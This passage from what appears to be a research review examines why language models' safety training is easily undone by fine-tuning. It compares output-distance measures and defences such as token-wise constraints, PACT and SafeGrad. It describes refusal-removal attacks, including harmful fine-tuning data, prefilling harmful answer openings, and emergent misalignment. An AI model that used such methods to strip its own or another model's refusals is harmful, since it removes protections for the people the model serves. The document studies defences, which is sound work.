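General knowledge scores were nearly the same in all six models, so this comparison of unlearning methods is better controlled than most. The paper emphasises the rise in accuracy, which in cybersecurity was 5.7 points with the dominant components removed and over 17 points otherwise. That exaggerates the benefit, because two of the models started well below chance (25%), and returning to chance requires no knowledge. Final accuracy is a fairer measure, which differed by about five or six points in cybersecurity and three in biology.

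All of these models also used a second technique, which removes dominant components from the gradients. Without it, Minor Component Unlearning lowered RMU's cybersecurity accuracy after relearning only from 54.6% to 53.9%. The direction of the change therefore seems to matter, but the size of the effect depends on the rest of the procedure. The experiments also tested factual knowledge, and refusals may behave differently.

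*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model trained to stop producing toxic language can stay close to the original on harmless text and still resist relearning, if training also changes its internal representations. The loss includes a KL penalty that keeps the outputs on harmless text near the original model's. A second term makes the internal representations of toxic text indistinguishable from those of harmless text. The resulting models resisted relearning better than models trained with DPO and other methods that act only on outputs.

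### KL divergence and forgetting

The best evidence for output distance comes from research on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025; presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Both could teach a model a new task equally well, but the model forgot less with reinforcement learning.

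To find out why, they looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under either kind of training. The best predictor they found was the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, averaged over prompts from the new task, where $\pi_0$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\pi$ is the model after it. They call $\pi_0$ the base model, but their language experiments started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an aligned model. This divergence averages over the original model's replies, whereas the usual KL penalty averages over the replies of the model being trained.

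Shenfeld and colleagues' most detailed experiment used a small network that had learnt to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. For a picture of an even digit, any even answer counted as correct, so many output distributions were equally accurate. They fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. They fitted a quadratic curve relating this forgetting to each possible predictor. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that each curve accounts for.

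| Predictor | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the original model's outputs | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, averaged over the fine-tuned model's outputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weight change, weighted by the Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
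| Change in activations, L2 | 0.55 |
| Change in activations, sum of absolute values | 0.52 |

The Fisher-weighted distance's modest score is surprising. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the Fisher matrix on the old task, where the weighted distance should be roughly twice the KL divergence for small weight changes. The score suggests either that fine-tuning had moved the weights too far for this approximation to hold, or that the estimate of the matrix was too rough.

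They also tested the effect of distance directly. Among all the labellings that give perfect accuracy on the digits, they computed the one closest in KL divergence to the original network and used it for supervised training. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning caused as little forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. Forgetting therefore depended more on what the model learned to output than on the training algorithm.

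In language models, KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting less well, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their measurements. They say they don't yet know why a larger divergence on the new task disrupts old abilities.

Other studies of language models found a weaker link. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, and its tests of old abilities included two safety benchmarks. Across 18 training runs, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, equivalent to an $R^2$ of 0.27. One run of reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task produced a divergence of 70.6 nats and no loss on other tasks, while one run of supervised training on general knowledge produced only 3.0 nats and a loss of 14 points. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement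 learning made little difference to forgetting in most of the paper's comparisons.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a direct exception. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. The final model had a larger KL divergence from the original than the supervised model did, yet it kept more of its old abilities. It also kept more of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the original model had used for the task. They tested only one model, and its reinforcement learning stage started from the supervised model, so the experiment did not test the two methods separately.

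Exceptions like this are possible because KL divergence measures every change in the outputs. A model that rewords all its answers can have a large divergence and still be right as often as before. A small divergence guarantees that little has changed, but only on the prompts used to measure it. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound of this kind on the loss of an old skill, and notes that a penalty measured on the new task prevents forgetting only if the new prompts are similar enough to the old ones.

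Pinsker's inequality limits how far the refusal rate can fall. If the KL divergence between the aligned and fine-tuned models is $K$ nats on harmful prompts, the rate can't have fallen by more than $\sqrt{K/2}$, so a divergence of 0.02 nats allows a fall of at most ten percentage points. Measurements in *DataShield* are consistent with this. After fine-tuning on the harmless examples that *DataShield* rated least risky, the model's token-by-token divergence from the aligned model on harmful prompts stayed very small.

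### Side effects and deliberate removal

*RL's Razor* doesn't support the claim that aligned models are fragile because their outputs are close to the base model's. It measures the distance between a model before and after fine-tuning, whereas the claim concerns the distance between the base and aligned models, which is fixed before harmful fine-tuning begins. A large divergence after fine-tuning shows that the outputs changed a great deal, but not how many training steps the change took.

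The purpose of the training also differs. A business that fine-tunes a model on legal documents wants to keep the model's refusals, and it can favor a way of learning the task that changes the outputs less. An attacker wants to remove the refusals, and lowering the refusal rate on a harmful prompt from 88% to 12% requires a divergence of at least 1.5 nats on that prompt, whatever the method. A preference for solutions close to the aligned model can't protect the refusals, because no close solution would satisfy the attacker.

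Research on forgetting suggests a more plausible role for the KL penalty if we treat safety training as the new task. The base model's old abilities include writing harmful instructions. Safety training that stays close to the base model in KL divergence should leave most of those abilities intact, so later fine-tuning only has to get the model to use them. On this view, closeness matters because it preserves abilities, whether or not an unaligned model lies nearby in weight space.

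Even this version has a problem, because studies of forgetting measure whether a model can still do a task, not how quickly it could relearn the task. Siddiqui and colleagues studied image classifiers that had lost about half their accuracy on the chosen pictures and regained nearly all of it from other data. In the oracle-matching experiment, a model still relearned Korean quickly even though its outputs matched those of a model that had never learned the language. Abilities can therefore remain easy to recover after outputs change a lot, and a developer who dropped the penalty might gain little.

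### What correlations across methods cannot show

Most of these studies compare models made by different methods, and such models usually differ in several ways at once. One unlearning method may move the weights further, train for longer and damage general performance more than another, and any of these could slow relearning. A badly damaged model may recover little because it can no longer learn much. *Distance Is Not Enough* excluded collapsed models for this reason, but the remaining ones still varied in general performance. It compared two pruning methods at almost the same distance, about 120. The one with the higher FRAG score recovered about a third as much (0.05 against 0.14), but it also had lower general performance before relearning (0.37 against 0.50).

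The number of models can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 30 models in that study came from five methods, and models made by the same method tended to behave alike, so a correlation across them may mostly reflect a difference between two or three methods. Chen and colleagues' result has the same problem. Without the six reinforcement learning runs, which had low forgetting and mostly low divergence, the correlation in their published figures falls from 0.52 to about 0.37.

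A predictor that works for one set of models may also fail for another. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied 12 unlearning methods to four language models. Methods that produced similar forgetting changed the models' sensitivity to their weights by very different amounts, and each method's pattern varied with the model and the test. The study didn't measure relearning, so these differences may not affect it, but they make it risky to assume that a method will affect different models in the same way.

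None of these studies tested whether the measured distance between an aligned model's outputs and its base model's outputs predicts how quickly harmful behaviour returns. The most relevant evidence is Ji and colleagues' experiment, in which the models furthest from their base model needed the fewest unsafe examples to revert.

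## Experiments that hold outputs in place during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning removes far fewer refusals when the training procedure keeps the model's outputs close to the aligned model's. This does not by itself support the claim that aligned models are fragile because their outputs are close to the base model's, since that proposed cause concerns closeness to a different model. The developer has already set how close the aligned model is to the base model before fine-tuning begins, while whoever runs the fine-tuning has to impose the proposed defence of staying close to the aligned model.

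Constraining a model's outputs during fine-tuning can preserve its safety training even if closeness in output distribution doesn't explain why that training is so easily removed. Suppose an aligned model refuses a harmful prompt 88% of the time, and a constraint keeps the fine-tuned model within 0.001 nats of it on that prompt. By Pinsker's inequality, the refusal rate can fall by at most 2.2 percentage points. This bound doesn't depend on how often the base model refused, and it would hold even if the developer had trained the aligned model from scratch.

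### Where the aligned model differs from its base

This line of research began when Qi and colleagues measured where in a reply safety training changes a model. The KL divergence between two models' replies is a sum over token positions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{aligned}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{aligned}}}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

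Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before position $t$, and each term compares the two models' probabilities for the next token. For Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the terms were much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

However, this measurement used harmful answers to 330 requests, written by a version of GPT-3.5 without its safeguards, rather than the aligned models' own replies. The terms therefore don't add up to the divergence in the usual KL penalty. They show that if an aligned model began a harmful answer, it would continue much as the base model would.

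Two other tests support this reading. When Qi and colleagues started the base Llama model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they started the aligned model's replies with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, it gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time with five tokens and 57.0% with 40. Safety training had mostly changed how replies began, and the base model could already complete both refusals and harmful answers.

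Other kinds of safety training leave a different pattern from the one in the older chat models. In the reasoning models that Sun and colleagues studied, the divergence on safety prompts was high throughout the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which trains a model to assess each request and commit to a decision before replying, also reports a difference from the older chat models.

### Why the change concentrates on the first tokens

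The KL penalty could produce this concentration. Suppose the base model is the reference, all refusals earn the same reward, and all harmful answers earn the same reward as each other, but less than refusals. Once the opening of a reply settles whether it refuses or complies, all its possible continuations earn the same reward. The optimal policy therefore multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, $\exp(r/\beta)$, which leaves the next-token probabilities exactly as they were in the base model. All of the divergence then comes from the tokens that decide between refusing and complying.

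But training without a KL penalty could produce this concentration too. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) derives it from the gradients of ordinary supervised training on refusals. The loss on a token with probability $p$ is $-\ln p$, which pushes up that token's logit with strength $1-p$. If the base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95. Once the refusal has begun, if the model gives each later token a probability of 0.99, the push is only 0.01.

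Their formal result assumes that, after some position, the base model gives each token in the training reply a probability above $1-\epsilon$. The gradient of the next-token probabilities at those positions then has norm at most $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ bounds how fast the logits can change with the weights. Lyu and colleagues extend the argument to many gradient steps and to DPO, whose loss does depend on the base model.

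The assumption holds only loosely. In two Llama models, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. The push on a later token is then about half as strong as on an unlikely first token, and a refusal can have hundreds of later tokens. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the bound is uninformative because no set of next-token probabilities could exceed it. The theorem also requires a learning rate that shrinks as the number of steps grows, so it covers only training that moves the weights a short distance. The theorem offers a plausible reason for the concentration but doesn't establish how strong the effect should be.

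*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the pattern to next-token training in general. Early tokens are part of the context for every later prediction, so the weights that affect them receive gradients from many terms in the loss.

The penalty and ordinary gradients are both expected to concentrate divergence at the start, so finding this pattern in a model doesn't show that the penalty caused it. Researchers could learn more by training several models with different values of $\beta$ and measuring the divergence at each position.

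### Holding the first tokens in place

Fine-tuning also changes the model's predictions most at the first tokens of an answer. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss and gradients were largest at those tokens, and within a few steps the divergence from the aligned model was largest there too. Harmless data had a similar effect, because the chat model tended to open with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" while the training answers had no such opening. Training on dialogue summaries raised the rate of harmful answers to 22.1% in the first 10 steps, but the rate was only 25.5% after more than 600 steps.

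They therefore designed a fine-tuning objective that restrains the early tokens:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[-\sum_t\frac{2}{\beta_t}\ln\sigma\Big(\beta_t\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\Big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the fine-tuning data and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The constant $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the restraint at position $t$, which is easiest to see in the gradient. Let $r_t$ be the ratio inside the logarithm, so that $r_t=100$ means fine-tuning has made the token 100 times as probable as it was in the aligned model. The objective multiplies the ordinary gradient for that token by

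$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+r_t^{\beta_t}}.$$

At $r_t=100$, the multiplier is 0.77 for $\beta_t=0.1$, 0.18 for $\beta_t=0.5$ and 0.0002 for $\beta_t=2$. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The model can therefore learn new content later in its answers but quickly stops learning new openings.

The multiplier is 1 at the start of training, when the two models are identical, so a large first step can break the refusals before the constraint takes effect. To prevent this, Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10 steps, a common technique called warm-up. They also tested warm-up and the constraint separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave harmful answers to at most 1.5% of requests before fine-tuning.

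| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers: neither | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both | Task score: neither | Task score: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Examples of a fully obedient assistant | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
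| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The constraint provided most of the protection against harmful examples, though it needed the warm-up to reach 4.6%. With harmless data, the warm-up alone worked nearly as well as the two combined. A developer concerned only about accidental loss of refusals could therefore get most of the benefit seen in these tests from the warm-up, without a reference model.

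Focusing the restraint on early tokens mainly reduces the loss of accuracy on the new task. When every position was restrained equally with $\beta_t=2$, only 0.5% of answers were harmful after training on harmful examples, but accuracy after training on mathematics fell to 2.1%. With $\beta_t=0.5$, the figures were 7.2% and 34.8%. With $\beta_t=0.1$, the model was almost unprotected, and 86.2% of answers were harmful.

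The constraint was less effective in later tests. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary tasks mixed with 10% harmful examples. Harmful answers averaged 25.1% with the constraint and 70.7% without it. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) also used 10% harmful examples. Their constrained models complied with 34.5% to 80.0% of HarmBench requests, depending on the model and task. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on mathematics with the constraint, complied with 80.0% and was no better at mathematics than before training.

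The length of training may explain part of the difference. The multiplier $w_t$ slows learning but never reaches zero, so enough updates can still change the openings. Qi and colleagues trained on their harmful examples for at most 50 updates, Lu, Sha and colleagues for about 640, and Wang and colleagues for about 7,500. The studies also differ in their models, tests and learning rates, so this explanation needs a direct test.

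### Which outputs to hold, and on which prompts

Wang and colleagues propose a different constraint, called PACT, which applies to particular tokens wherever they occur. To choose the tokens, they compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model on safe replies to harmful requests and picked the 50 whose probability had risen most on average. These include "cannot", "I", "but" and the comma. Raising the logits of these tokens by 5 in the base model cut its compliance with harmful requests from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same with random tokens had almost no effect.

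During fine-tuning, PACT adds a KL penalty on these tokens, with more weight on those whose probability had risen most. After a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer, an aligned model often no longer favours refusing, so its predictions there are a poor target. PACT therefore has the model being trained match a blend of the aligned model's usual predictions and its predictions from the reply so far without the request. The predictions made without the request get more weight when the model being trained seems less certain how to refuse, mostly near the start of the reply.

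Wang and colleagues added the parts one at a time while training on news classification with 10% harmful examples:

| Version | Task accuracy | Harmful answers on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| KL penalty on all tokens | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| Penalty on the 50 tokens only | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| Tokens weighted by importance | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| Blended reference | 88.7% | 10.5% |
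| Blending fades later in the reply | 89.1% | 13.5% |

A plain KL penalty towards the aligned model left most of the harm, and the largest improvement came from changing the target to the blended reference. PACT's success is therefore weak evidence that staying close to the aligned model's actual outputs protects refusals. The ablation also doesn't show how well the blended reference would work on its own, because Wang and colleagues tested it only after adding the token selection and weighting. The full method also lowered the HarmBench rate from 87.0% to zero in Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, with no loss of accuracy.

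The plain penalty is weak because, on a harmful training example, it measures the models' closeness partway through a harmful answer, where the aligned model may itself be likely to continue. Measuring closeness on separate harmful prompts paired with refusals avoids this problem.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, do this with a set of 100 safety examples. At every step they compute $g_u$, the gradient of the loss on the customer's data, and $g_s$, the gradient of the KL divergence from the aligned model on the safety examples. If the two conflict, meaning that $g_u\cdot g_s<0$, they remove the part of $g_u$ that lies along the safety gradient. Writing $\hat g_s=g_s/\|g_s\|$ for the safety gradient's direction, this leaves

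$$\tilde g_u=g_u-(g_u\cdot\hat g_s)\,\hat g_s.$$

The update then follows $\tilde g_u+\rho\,g_s$, where $\rho$ sets the weight of the safety term. The gradients conflicted more as the share of harmful data grew, with their cosine similarity falling from 0.02 for entirely harmless data to −0.16 for entirely harmful data.

When Gemma-3-4B was fine-tuned to classify film reviews on data containing 5% to 25% harmful examples, SafeGrad kept the average rate of harmful answers to 4.0%, compared with 49.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. Task accuracy fell by less than one point.

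Yi and colleagues compared two versions of the safety term, both with the gradient projection. One trained on the text of refusals, and the other, a KL term, matched the aligned model's probabilities. With 20% harmful data, the first gave 11.7% harmful answers and the second gave 4.4%. With 10% harmful data and only 10 safety examples, they gave 31.5% and 4.6%. Matching the full distribution therefore helped, especially when safety examples were scarce. The projection probably helped too, since an older method that mixes refusals into the training data without it gave 32.7% with 20% harmful data. None of these comparisons used the KL term without the projection, so they don't show how much it would achieve alone.

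### How an output constraint steers the weights

The local formula for KL divergence shows why an output constraint can work better than a limit on weight distance. If fine-tuning has moved the weights by $\Delta$ from the aligned model, the gradient of the divergence is about $F\Delta$. For equal movements, a KL penalty therefore pulls back 10,000 times as hard along a direction of curvature 1 as along one of curvature 0.0001, whereas a penalty on Euclidean distance pulls back equally hard along both. If the KL penalty is computed on harmful prompts, it mainly restricts movement in the directions that affect refusals and leaves the weights free to learn the new task in others.

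Like the token-wise constraint, SafeGrad has no effect at the first update. $\Delta$ is zero then, so the KL term has no gradient to project against. The projection also removes only the first-order conflict, so larger steps can still reduce refusals through curvature.

Lu, Sha and colleagues compared the two kinds of constraint in practice. They trained a model on harmful examples while limiting its Euclidean distance from the aligned weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance went from 0.90 to 0.88, but harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%. Harmless training without the limit moved the weights by more than 2, so the limit was already tighter than ordinary training needs, yet it didn't preserve refusals. A tight enough limit would prevent any change.

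They then constrained the final hidden state, the vector from which the network calculates its next-token probabilities, at the end of eight harmful prompts. This nearly fixes the first token of the reply. The new constraint left 5.7% of answers harmful, compared with 25.1% for the token-wise constraint in the same experiments, and average task performance was the same as with undefended training. Constraining an earlier layer worked much less well because the later layers could still change the outcome. Even constraining layer 30 of 32 left 55.9% of answers harmful.

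The weight experiment partly supports the original explanation, because it found an unaligned model within a distance of 0.9 of the aligned one. But it didn't test whether the unaligned model resembled the base model, or whether its distance from the aligned model depended on how far safety training had moved the outputs.

### Output constraints can block useful learning

A penalty that holds outputs in place restricts useful changes as well as harmful ones. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested one in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code or on bad legal, medical or security advice, and added a KL penalty, computed on the training data, for diverging from the original model.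 The penalty cut misaligned answers to general questions by at least 90% in all four cases. With bad medical advice, it cut them from 19.8% to 1.6%.

The same penalty prevented the model from learning algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped. Ordinary fine-tuning solved 30% to 38% of these problems, while the penalized model solved at most 1%, no better than before training. The task requires answers that have very low probability under the original model, and the penalty discourages such answers. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the penalized model scored slightly higher than the unconstrained one (44.6% against 41.6%).

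The choice of training data can hold outputs in place without any penalty. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared training on human answers to everyday questions with training on the model's own answers to the same questions, and found that the model's own answers damaged safety much less. On average, a model's own samples give a gradient of zero at the starting weights, so this training should change the outputs little. The result fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that models forget less when they learn a task while staying close to their existing outputs. But a customer who wants the model to learn something new can't rely on answers the model already gives.

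### Who has to adopt the constraint

All these defences change the training procedure, so they protect a model only if the person training it uses them. That is realistic for a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data and keeps the weights on its own servers, because the company chooses the loss and customers only supply the examples. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) fine-tuned three models under a constraint on harmful replies. Even though half the training data was harmful, their harm rates stayed equal to or statistically indistinguishable from the aligned model's.

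Someone who downloads the weights can leave the constraint out. A constraint during one round of fine-tuning also doesn't necessarily protect the model in the next. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but the misalignment appeared after a small amount of further training without the penalty.

Like the contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning, these experiments show that the same aligned model can easily lose its safety training or keep it, depending on how it is fine-tuned. They don't show whether an aligned model whose outputs were further from its base model's would have kept more of its safety training under ordinary fine-tuning.

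### Moving the later tokens away from the base model

Another experiment by Qi and colleagues comes closer to that question because it changed the aligned model itself. They further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. In about half the examples, the reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. To preserve the model's other behaviour, they also trained it on its own answers to ordinary instructions. After this training, the model diverged much more from the base model at later positions in harmful answers.

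The resulting model kept more of its refusals under ordinary fine-tuning, without any constraint or warm-up.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers: original chat model | Harmful answers: model with extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Examples of a fully obedient assistant | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
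| School mathematics | 3.3% | 0.9% |

This is some of the best evidence that moving outputs further from the base model can make safety training more durable, at least against fine-tuning on harmless data. It conflicts with Ji and colleagues' experiment, in which the models furthest from their base reverted after the fewest unsafe examples. This may be because the kind of change matters more than the size of the divergence. Ji and colleagues' models moved further from their base by training on more examples of ordinary safe answers, while the model here did so by learning to stop partway through a harmful answer.

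The extra training could also have helped for reasons unrelated to distance, such as the additional training on refusals. A fairer comparison would train a second copy of the chat model on the same 256 requests with ordinary refusals, for the same number of steps, and then fine-tune both copies at several learning rates. If the second copy kept refusing for just as long, the divergence at later positions would not explain the benefit.
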